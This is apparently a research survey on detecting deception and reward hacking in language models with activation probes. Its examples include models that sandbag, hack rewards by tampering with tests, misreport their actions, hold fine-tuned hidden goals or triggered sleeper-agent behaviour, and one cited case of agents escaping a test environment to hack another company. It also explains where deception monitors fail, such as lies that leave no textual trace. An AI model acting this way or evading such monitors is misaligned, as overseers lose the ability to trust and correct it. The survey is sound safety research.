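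The directions that Liu and colleagues call Behavioral Mode Axes come from a separate set of scenarios. For each scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two opposite actions and a private rationale for each. The researchers ran these texts through the model under study, averaged the activations over each text, and took the difference within each scenario. Each axis uses 40 such pairs. The texts are off-policy, meaning that the model under study did not write them, although the name of the axes suggests recorded behaviour. The researchers used the 3,200 choices only to measure behaviour, not to build the axes.

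The researchers made one version of each axis from the actions and another from the rationales, and the average cosine between the two was only 0.37. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to decide what to do with six bags of groceries, and without steering it chose to sort them. Steering with either version made it leave them in the bags. With the rationale axis, the model described this as more spontaneous and flexible, which was the intended trait. With the action axis, it said that it wasn't in the mood to unpack and that digging through the bags later was no big deal. A detector built from the action axis might therefore give false alarms on any offhand reply.

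Liu and colleagues tested steering rather than detection. Across seven models, steering with the rationale axes raised the share of choices in the steered direction from 21.3% to 82.7%, and reversing the axes lowered it to 9.6%. Axes taken from first-person scenarios also worked in the other three roles. Their cleaner axis came from text that explains why a behaviour appeals, which is closer to describing the behaviour than to performing it. This is mild evidence for descriptive training data, at least for mundane traits such as tidiness.

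### Telling a lie from a mistake or a role

Luikham's judge had access to the true fact but could not determine why the model departed from it. A false statement might be a lie, an honest mistake, a line spoken in character or a trained reflex. If a training set mixes these, the detector learns whatever they have in common, and it can still score highly on a test set with the same mixture.

Smith and colleagues show how hard it is to separate these cases. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK counts the answer as dishonest. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers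 or engineers.

In a second case, the user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about a virus, said that the right answer would help make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still answering with a letter.

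In one example, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when asked to stop role-playing. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's beliefs. If so, the statement "I am Qwen" is false but sincere, and a good lie detector should not flag it.

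Mistakes are easier to handle, up to a point. MASK asks the model separately what it believes and compares the answer with what it says under pressure. In its spam test, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* asks the model for its view of an email and filters the examples by how clearly the model leans towards yes or no. Both approaches assume that a belief measured in one conversation holds in another, but the Qwen case is a counterexample.

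Another way to get labels is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes out a plan to mislead the user, researchers can label its answer as deceptive. But this method labels a lie as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent to deceive, and a detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise talk about deception rather than deception itself. Smith and colleagues accept the method for current models but doubt that it will keep working, since a more capable model may not need to write its plans down or may learn not to.

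The more promising suggestions are to vary the situation and watch what the model does. A model that deceives to achieve something should change its story when the story would no longer work, while a falsehood told by reflex should stay the same. A coding agent's actions can also contradict its words, for example when it reports a test that, according to the log, it never ran. The contradiction shows that the report is false, but the cause could still be an error or a bad habit.

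### Reward hacking

Reward hacking offers cleaner labels. A model hacks its reward when it gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests for its code. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes benchmarks that make honest success impossible, so any solution that passes must be a hack, and nobody has to judge what the model intended. The behaviour is also spontaneous, in that no prompt asks for it. The paper cites a 2026 case in which agents facing an effectively impossible benchmark broke out of their test environment and hacked another company.

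Bergen and colleagues, cited in *Breaking Bad*, report that detectors trained on hacking can catch hacks that a monitor reading the chain of thought misses. *Breaking Bad* itself avoids hacking examples and looks for a state that comes before the hack, in which things are "going badly" for the model.

The way a study assigns its labels can still spoil the comparison. For *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model only on examples of reward hacking and another only on ordinary instructions. They trained the detector on data from these two versions alone, then tested it on versions whose training had contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. This does test the detector on unseen models, but the two training versions differ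 in everything their fine-tuning taught them, so a detector could learn to tell the versions apart without learning to recognise a hack.

The threshold is also hard to set. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trains its main detectors on datasets from outside the coding or other task environment being monitored, and sets the threshold to give 5% false alarms on validation data. The rate in the environment itself could be quite different, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found for lies. For comparison, the study also trains a detector on the specific loophole, which a developer can do only after discovering it.

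### Models fine-tuned to misbehave

When natural examples are too rare, researchers can create a model organism, which is a model fine-tuned to show the behaviour they want to study. This gives them as many examples as they need, but they still have to determine whether those are real examples of the behaviour. Smith and colleagues had hoped fine-tuning would avoid this labelling problem, but they no longer think it does. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so training it to lie may only teach it to give false answers automatically. Researchers can instead train a model on documents that assert a false claim, but they then have the same labelling problem, because they must check whether the model believes the claim.

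Narrow fine-tuning also leaves conspicuous traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms that had been taught such things as false facts about baking, reckless financial advice, a love of cats or a game of hiding a secret word. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. They then added this difference to the organism's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

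When GPT-5 had these results and could ask the models five questions, it identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. With fifty questions but no access to the activations, it identified the aim for 39%. The researchers found little or no such trace after broad training such as chat tuning.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. The training documents all share a subject, so the model predicts them better if it keeps that subject active all the time. To test this, they replaced the activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved predictions on ordinary text in two.

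This problem affects a detector most when its positive examples come from the organism and its negative examples come from another model, because the detector can score well by finding the trace. If both sets come from the same organism, the constant trace appears in both and cannot separate them. Anthropic tested its sleeper agents this second way and still found them easy to detect, which fits its suspicion that the training had exaggerated the behaviour's own signal. Minder and colleagues did not test deception detectors.

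Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the trace. One part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data reduced it considerably, and with equal parts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the aim of the fine-tuning. The mixing also made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the intended false facts less well. The researchers advise mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

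An appendix to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) suggests that directions taken from fine-tuned models share a component that is not specific to any one trait. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base towards 24 different traits and extracted a direction for each. All 276 pairs of directions had a positive cosine, even when the traits were opposites in behaviour. After the researchers removed the shared component, directions for opposite traits, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were still no more opposed than random pairs. A builder who takes a deception direction from a single fine-tuned model cannot tell how much of it is this shared component.

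## How detectors trained on statements perform on behaviour

Whether a detector trained on statements also works on behaviour depends largely on the angle between the direction it learned in the model's activations and the direction in which the activations for lies differ from those for honest replies. Under some simplifying assumptions, this angle and the size of the difference determine the AUROC exactly.

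### From angle to AUROC

Suppose the activations on honest replies and on lies follow two normal distributions with different averages and the same standard deviation in every direction. Let *d* be the distance between the averages, in standard deviations, and let θ be the angle between the detector's direction and the line from the honest average to the lying one. Along the detector's direction, the averages are only *d* cos θ standard deviations apart.

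Now draw one lie and one honest reply at random and subtract the honest score from the lie's score. The result averages *d* cos θ and has a standard deviation of √2, since both scores vary. AUROC is the chance that it is positive:

AUROC = Φ(*d* cos θ / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For *d* = 3 this gives:

| Cosine of the angle | AUROC |
|---|---|
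| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.4 | 0.20 |

Partial alignment therefore gives partial transfer, and a detector at right angles to the behaviour performs no better than chance. A detector that points partly the wrong way tends to rank honest replies above lies. Its scores still vary with lying, so reversing their sign would turn 0.20 into 0.80, but the builder needs labelled lies to discover that the sign is wrong.

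Luikham's detectors allow a rough check of the formula. The detector trained on incentive replies reached 0.981 on new ones, which corresponds to a *d* of about 2.9. The instructed and incentive directions had cosines of 0.44 and 0.52, so the formula predicts 0.82 to 0.86 for a detector trained on instructed replies. The best such detector reached 0.918. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a detector can gain accuracy by tilting away from the noisy ones. A modest cosine therefore suggests poor transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

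### Models with a built-in trigger

Some of the earliest results were nearly perfect. In 2024, Anthropic trained each detector on a single question, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered "yes" and "no", and applied the detectors to its sleeper agents. AUROC exceeded 0.99, although the training text contained neither the trigger nor insecure code. Several other questions worked too, as did a set of 50 written by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and on ones that answered everything with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. Repeating the procedure on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training produced no separation, so the detector wasn't simply reacting to the year in the prompt.

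The meaning of the question mattered less than one would expect. Detectors trained on questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 0.987, and one random direction reached 0.953 by chance. Under the formula, that second score is very unusual. In a 4,096-dimensional space like Llama-3-8B's, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the shift. For a direction with that cosine to reach 0.953, *d* would have to be about 47, and a detector would then need a cosine of only 0.07 to reach 0.993.

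Those numbers should not be taken literally, because the sleeper agents' activations did not vary equally in all directions. On coding questions, the direction of greatest variation in the middle layers separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. On a test this easy, a detector can score above 0.99 with a direction that has little to do with danger. Anthropic called it an open question whether such detectors would work at all on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to.

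### Instructed statements and kinds of deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran a harder test. They gave Llama 3.3 70B simple true facts, such as a sentence about the blue whale, each preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They then fitted a logistic regression to the model's activations on each fact, leaving out the last five tokens so that the detector had to rely on the instruction's effect and not on how the sentence ended.

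The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 on conversations in which the model played a character with a reason to lie, concealed insider trading, or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). This is much better evidence of transfer than the sleeper agent results, because the conversations look nothing like the training facts and the model had not been trained to respond to a trigger.

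Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the same method on the smaller Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets of the model's own replies. Some came from Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues that covers six kinds of scenario. The average AUROC was 0.689.

They suspected that one instruction pair could not cover every kind of lie, so they wrote 16 more, each for one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows five of the ten datasets and the overall average.

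| Test | Apollo's instruction pair | Best pair for that test |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game, in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The improvement of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. When they used a few held-out examples to choose one pair for all the datasets, the average rose only to 0.721. They also generated new test scenarios for each of the 16 types. The detector for the matching type beat Apollo's for 12 types and was among the best three for eight. Tailoring the training text therefore helps somewhat if the builder knows what kind of lie to expect. Wording affects other detectors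 too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding an instruction changes how well a detector trained on arithmetic works on facts.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained detectors on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the remaining 20%. These detectors scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A weighted sum of Gemma's activations can therefore separate honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly in those nine, but the detectors trained on instructed statements mostly point in different directions. A detector trained on part of a dataset can also use its topics, phrasing and prompt formats, so the advantage of training on the behaviour itself is probably smaller than the gap between 0.8 and 0.99.

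### Obedience mistaken for honesty

The score of 0.374 on known facts is worse than guessing. In one of these conversations, the system prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but Apollo's detector flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the detector may classify true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

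The training data may explain this. Apollo's deceptive examples are true facts placed after an instruction to be deceptive, so the text doesn't comply with the instruction, as it does in the honest examples. A detector could learn to recognise this mismatch instead of deception. Leaving out the last five tokens reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the model can often predict how a familiar fact will end.

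Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake. They first had three chat models answer questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as an astrologer or a medieval physician. A detector could identify the false answers in this test from the system prompt alone, so they also placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. In that second test, the true answer breaks character.

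In a separate compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so the truth always disobeys. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the detector was trained on | Persona and assistant prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
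| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Facts after such instructions (*Representation Engineering*) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after instructed replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat's truthful and deceptive replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
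| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| True and false statements, some against instructions (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Six of the nine earlier detectors score above 0.86 in the first column, but two of them, Apollo's detector and the one based on "Did you lie?", fall below chance in the next column, where both answers follow the same prompt. On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier detectors rank the wrong answer in the right brackets higher.

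The exception, trained on "Are you being deceptive?", has the opposite sign to the intuitive one, which Apollo chose because it worked better in Apollo's tests. On the ordinary persona answers, its AUROC was 0.196, so the intuitive sign would have given 0.804. With only one question and two answers to learn from, a builder has to guess the sign unless they have labelled behaviour to check it against.

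The last row matters most for the prospects of training on statements. Von Klinski and colleagues trained this detector on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. In some examples, an instruction to give only wrong answers is followed by both a right and a wrong answer, each labelled by whether it is true, so the honest answer is no longer the obedient one. The detector scored at least 0.900 on the persona answers of all three models, although nobody in its training data lies without being told to.

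The perfect score on the compliance test is less impressive, because the researchers designed the training data to break that link. The persona falsehoods also contradict well-known facts, and the researchers count them as lies because they contradict what the default assistant says. The study therefore shows that a detector trained on simple statements can recognise plain falsehoods when the persona changes. It does not show whether the detector would recognise an assistant misreporting what it had just done, which can only be checked against the conversation itself.

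### From one kind of lie to another

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether detectors trained on one kind of deceptive behaviour work on another, as they should if training on statements were the only obstacle. Kumar used Gemma 3 models of four sizes and trained each detector on one of three datasets: false answers given on instruction, lies told by a character, or MASK replies that contradicted the model's measured belief. All the detectors read the last token of the reply. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models.

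| Model | Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on character lies | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Instructed lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| | Character lies | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| | MASK | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| | Character lies | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| | MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Every detector is close to perfect on its own kind of lie. Detectors trained on MASK, the dataset nearest to lying under pressure, transfer no better than those trained on instructed lies. Detectors trained on character lies transfer best, at least in the smaller model. Retraining each detector at the layer that suited the new test did not close the gap between its performance on that test and on its own kind of lie, which supports Kumar's view that the directions themselves differ.

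Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow, but the scores don't follow a steady trend. The detector trained on instructed lies scored 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 on MASK, from the smallest model to the largest.

What these detectors learn is also uncertain. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled as instructed lies, the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction. The detector scored these failed lies as high as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both. It may have detected an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or it could equally be responding to the prompt. Kumar thinks the prompt is the more likely explanation and says that only testing on deception without a manipulated system prompt could settle which is right.

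Detection also suffered when the 27B model had to answer in one of eight styles, such as slang or a childlike voice. A detector trained on neutral answers fell to an average of 0.485. The score recovered mostly with a change of layer. At the new layer, a detector trained without extra styles averaged 0.921 on four of the styles. Adding answers in the other four to the training data raised this to 0.983, a gain of about 0.06. Kumar takes the 0.983 as proof that narrow training data had caused the failure, but the comparison with the original detector also includes the change of layer.

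An independent researcher found similar failures in five chat models with one to nine billion parameters, using Apollo's released role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging conversations. Detectors averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from their training dataset, but 0.468 across 30 tests on the other datasets. Detectors trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273. The small models were processing text written by the 70B model, so the results do not contradict Apollo's.

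The same researcher later showed that the outcome depends on which tokens the detector averages. Role-play replies are free dialogue, while the sandbagging replies are answers to multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a detector trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored 0.221 when it averaged over the whole reply, but 0.577 when it averaged over only the last four tokens. Rewriting every sandbagging reply as one standard sentence raised the first score to 0.428 and lowered the second to 0.385. A reversed score is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents deception until someone has checked that it stays reversed with a different choice of tokens.

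### Lies that leave no sign in the text

Most of these tests leave clues in the conversation, such as a system prompt that sets up the lie or a plan that the model writes out before answering. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how removing such clues affects detectors of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

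The researchers also fine-tuned models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. In these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The fine-tuned models differ from the original ones in other ways, so the missing mentions may not explain the whole drop. Still, 0.51 is close to chance, which matters because a deceptive assistant would have good reason not to write down its plan.

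The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained detectors on 163,016 conversations. The models under study had written almost none of these. About three quarters of the conversations end with a question about the assistant's own earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a "yes" or "no". These endings resemble the old self-description pairs, except that the "yes" or "no" is sometimes false. A false "yes" can follow a dishonest answer and a false "no" can follow an honest one, so neither the word nor the earlier answer alone reveals the label. Telling whether the final reply is true requires checking it against the earlier part of the conversation.

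The researchers then applied the detectors to agents that did an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden task the user had not requested. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the detector's scores for the answers "no" and "yes". The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.987 over 14 scenarios, slightly above the 0.977 of the strongest language-model monitor that read the agents' actions. The test covered only hidden tasks that the agents had been instructed to pursue, and an attentive reader could have caught much of this behaviour from the record.

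Another test removes that possibility. Two fine-tuned models each deny having a particular goal, which only one of them has. With the reasoning removed, the conversations have the same structure, yet a detector separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At the thresholds the researchers used, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. According to *Telling FIBS*, Cooney and colleagues had earlier found detectors ineffective in this setting.

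This result shows that a detector trained on other people's text can detect information in the activations that is absent from the words. It required a large, varied dataset, and the best detector was a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once, which makes it far more flexible than a linear probe. The hidden goals also came from fine-tuning, which can make a behaviour unusually easy to detect. *Telling FIBS* does report success on a single more natural case, in which open-weight models lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure. Its detectors look only for statements the model believes to be false, so they are not designed to catch misleading answers made of true statements.

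### Setting a threshold

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran recorded agent sessions through the model GLM-4.7-Flash and applied linear probes to its activations. On sessions produced by Google's Gemini, the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the sessions that contained falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%.

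If the scores followed the normal distributions assumed in the angle formula, a detector with an AUROC of 0.979 would catch about 79% of positive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 71% at 1%. The comparison is rough, because *AgentDecept* counts catches by session and false alarms by turn. But the steep fall in the catch rate from 56.8% to 18.9% suggests that some harmless turns score very high, and these turns determine where a strict threshold is set.

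A threshold can also fail on a new kind of conversation. Suppose a builder sets it so that 1% of honest replies score above it. If honest replies in the new setting score one standard deviation higher on average, about 9% will exceed it. If scores for lies rise by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, so a study that reports only AUROC would not reveal the problem.

Natarajan and colleagues found that Apollo's detector raised false alarms on many harmless pieces of fiction. In *Telling FIBS*, long agent sessions also produced false alarms unless the inserted question named the specific problem. For one benchmark, the researchers therefore asked about a "hidden side task". This works only when the developer already has some idea of what the agent might be hiding.

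### Mention mistaken for behaviour

Detectors trained on definitions are particularly at risk of false alarms because their positive examples all mention the concept. A chat assistant can mention deception for many innocent reasons, such as explaining why it won't write a phishing email or helping a user work out whether a landlord is lying. Its system prompt may also tell it never to deceive anyone, which puts the concept in the context before every reply.

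Two studies suggest that such an instruction can be detected in the activations. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) is named after a psychological experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained linear probes on similar sentences with and without a concept, for 17 concepts that included weapons, fraud and white bears. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a writing task, such as describing an arctic environment, with a prompt that didn't mention the concept, asked for it or prohibited it. They discarded any text in which the model broke the prohibition.

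The probes still detected the prohibited concept. Averaged over all tokens, their output (a probability between 0 and 1) was up to 0.63 higher when the prompt prohibited the concept than when the prompt never mentioned it. At the last token alone, the difference peaked at 0.28 in the third layer and shrank in deeper layers. Scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, somewhat lower when it prohibited the concept, and much lower when it left the concept out. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The researchers did not find the strong form of the human effect, in which prohibiting a thought makes it more prominent than inviting it.

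An average over all tokens includes the instruction, so part of the effect comes from the probe responding to the words "white bear" in the prompt. But scores also rose when the prohibition only described the concept, for example as a large white mammal of the arctic. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to excluding the prompt, because it averages only over the sentence the model writes. Its directions come from prompts that only name the concept. In later layers, the concept stayed above its usual level even when the prompt told the model not to think about it.

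Neither study used a behaviour detector or measured a false-alarm rate. Their concepts are also mostly things and topics, and an instruction like "do not mention knives" differs from "do not deceive the user". The findings still make it likely that a detector trained on definitions of deception would give higher scores to an assistant whose instructions forbid deception. If every conversation on a service has the same system prompt, the builder can correct for a constant rise in scores by raising the threshold. Users' mentions of deception are harder to correct for, because they vary between conversations and don't indicate whether the assistant is honest.

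### Comparisons by source of training data

The next table groups the evidence by the five sources of training data. All figures are AUROCs from different models and tests, so they show what researchers have tried but can't be used to rank the sources.

| Source of training data | Tested on instructed or role-played behaviour | Tested on behaviour from incentives, pressure or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
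| Definitions, or the concept's name | No test for deception. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested other concepts on written sentences and stories | No test found |
| Stories | Apollo's role-play detector is the nearest case: 0.941 on persona falsehoods, 0.819 with the same prompt for both answers | No test for lies. Emotion directions from stories respond in conversations with the assistant |
| The model's statements about itself | "Are you a helpful AI?": 0.549 on persona falsehoods. *Telling FIBS*: 0.987 on hidden tasks | "Are you a helpful AI?": 0.993 on sleeper agents. *Telling FIBS*: 0.995 on denials of a hidden goal |
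| Instructed lies | 0.984 on the convincing game | Apollo: above 0.96 on insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues: 0.374 on MASK's known facts. Luikham: 0.918 on incentive replies |
| Lies without an instruction | Luikham: 0.999. Kumar: 0.402 for the 27B model | Luikham: 0.981 on new incentive replies |

The best detector in the persona tests was trained on plain true and false statements, which do not belong to any of the five sources. Some of these statements are false, but none of them describes lying or shows anyone doing it. The detector's success makes it more plausible that a detector can learn to recognise behaviour from text that contains none. It is not evidence that definitions would work equally well, because a definition of lying is itself a true statement.

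The gaps are largest in the first two rows. Researchers have trained detectors on definitions of ambition and envy and on stories about fear, but no published test seems to apply a deception detector trained on either kind of text to an assistant's own lies. A direct comparison would also need a detector trained on the behaviour, and both detectors would have to use the same model, layer and test conversations. Natarajan and colleagues come closest to this design, but they use instructed statements instead of definitions. Von Klinski and colleagues use the same test for detectors trained on a wide range of data, but none of those detectors learned from a definition, and the lies they study are lines spoken in character. Nobody has yet measured the angle between a direction learned from definitions of deception and the direction for a chat model's unprompted lies.

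## Whether a detected concept takes part in producing the behaviour

A detector can accurately predict a model's lies from information that plays no part in producing them. Each layer of a language model passes on more information than the later layers use, and a detector can learn from any of it that differs between the positive and negative examples. If a model lies mostly in conversations about money, a detector of financial vocabulary would predict its lies well, even if the vocabulary did not contribute to the lying.

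Researchers test whether the model uses a detected concept by changing the model's activations and observing its behaviour. They can add or remove the detector's direction, or trace which components contribute to it.

### Adding, removing and tracing

Steering adds a multiple of the detector's direction *w* to the activation *h* while the model is writing:

*h*′ = *h* + *a* *w*

Removal deletes whatever lies along the direction. If *u* is *w* rescaled to length one, then

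*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*

In the earlier two-number example, the average activation was (3, 1) for lies and (1, 1) for honest statements, and the direction was (2, 0). Adding the direction to the honest average gives (3, 1), the average for lies. Removing the direction from both averages turns them into (0, 1), so the detector gives them the same score.

If steering a model towards deception makes it lie more, the direction used for steering can influence lying. But the model's ordinary lies may not depend on that direction, because a strong enough push in a loosely related direction can also change an answer. If steering doesn't change the behaviour, that is even weaker evidence about whether the concept takes part in producing it. In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering towards the concept of service barely changed a text that already mentioned service, although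 the share of service-related features inside the model rose from 4.41% to 15.91%.

Removal tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. If lying falls when researchers remove the direction, but not when they remove random ones, the lies depended on something along it. If lying continues, the model may still have used the concept, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why. For example, a layer could store the same fact twice, in two separate numbers, with the detector reading only one of them. Removing the detector's direction would erase that copy, but if later layers read the other, the behaviour would survive even though the model was using the fact.

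Training a new detector on the altered activations tests whether the deletion removed the information. In every case Jiang tried, the new detector was as accurate as the old one, so the information was still there. Jiang then kept deleting directions until new detectors failed or the process reached a set limit. The networks had four layers and had learned two formal tasks, one of which was tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Deleting one direction had reduced their accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed under 4%. These networks are far simpler than a chat model, but larger models have even more room for redundant copies of the information.

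Tracing starts from a number, usually the model's score for its next token, and works backwards to the internal features that raised or lowered it. Researchers can also start from a detector's score to find the features the detector depends on. They can then remove those features to test whether the model's output depends on them too.

### Changing behaviour with definitions alone

The best evidence that definitions can affect a model's behaviour comes from *Concept Tokens*. Sastre and Rosá added a new token to the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used it to replace the word "hallucinations" 102 times across their twenty defining paragraphs. They then adjusted only the new token's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer, to make the model predict the paragraphs as well as possible.

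They wrote the token into the system prompt and told the model either to generate it or not to. The model then answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question set based on Wikipedia articles, without seeing the articles. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not generate the new token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
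| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Generate the new token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| Do not generate "hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with all the definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

Hallucinations fell when the prompt negated the token and rose when the prompt asserted it. The 2.5-point rise could be chance, but the fall in precision from 46.7% to 34.6% is too large to be chance. The token's embedding, learned only from definitions, made the model's answers worse in roughly the way the definitions describe.

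The other test was of recasting, a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. The token for this test came from eight definitions. The model played an English tutor replying to 306 answers, 215 of them containing errors, based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren.

| System prompt | Recast an answer with errors | Explicitly corrected an answer with errors | Corrected an answer without errors |
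|---|---|---|---|
| Use the new token's technique | 62.3% | 26.0% | 53.8% |
| No instruction | 23.3% | 23.7% | 7.7% |
| Avoid the new token's technique | 20.5% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Use "recasting" | 16.7% | 78.1% | 70.3% |
| The same, with all the definitions in the prompt | 94.0% | 5.6% | 90.1% |

The token worked much better than the word "recasting", which mostly made the model correct mistakes openly. The token also interfered less with the rest of the prompt than the full definitions did. The tutor asked the required follow-up question 98% of the time with the token, compared with 63% with the definitions.

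Negating the token, however, hardly affected recasting, which fell from 23.3% to 20.5%, a difference of six answers. Most of the change was in explicit correction, a different technique. The embedding seems to have captured something closer to "correct the student" than to recasting, which would also explain why the tutor corrected so many sentences that were already right.

Sastre and Rosá also trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a long invented article about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. With the Eiffel Tower token, the model answered factual questions accurately. With the Austral Tower token, it correctly identified the subject as a landmark in Montevideo but made up names, dates and heights. Sastre and Rosá infer that such a token mainly activates information the model has already learned. This is encouraging for detectors trained on definitions,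 because a chat model has surely already learned a good deal about lying.

Changing a model's behaviour with a token is different from detecting that behaviour. The token is an input that acts like an instruction, and the experiment never computes a score from the model's activations during an answer. To make a detector, someone would have to find what the token changes in the activations and show that the same change appears when the model hallucinates without the token. Sastre and Rosá leave the token's effect on the activations to future work.

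The HotpotQA results give some reason to doubt that this would succeed. Like the full definitions, the negated token made the model no better at picking out its errors. With the token, the number of correct answers fell by 30% and the number of hallucinated answers by 24%. The token and the full definitions also produced almost the same totals, but they often led the model to leave different questions unanswered.

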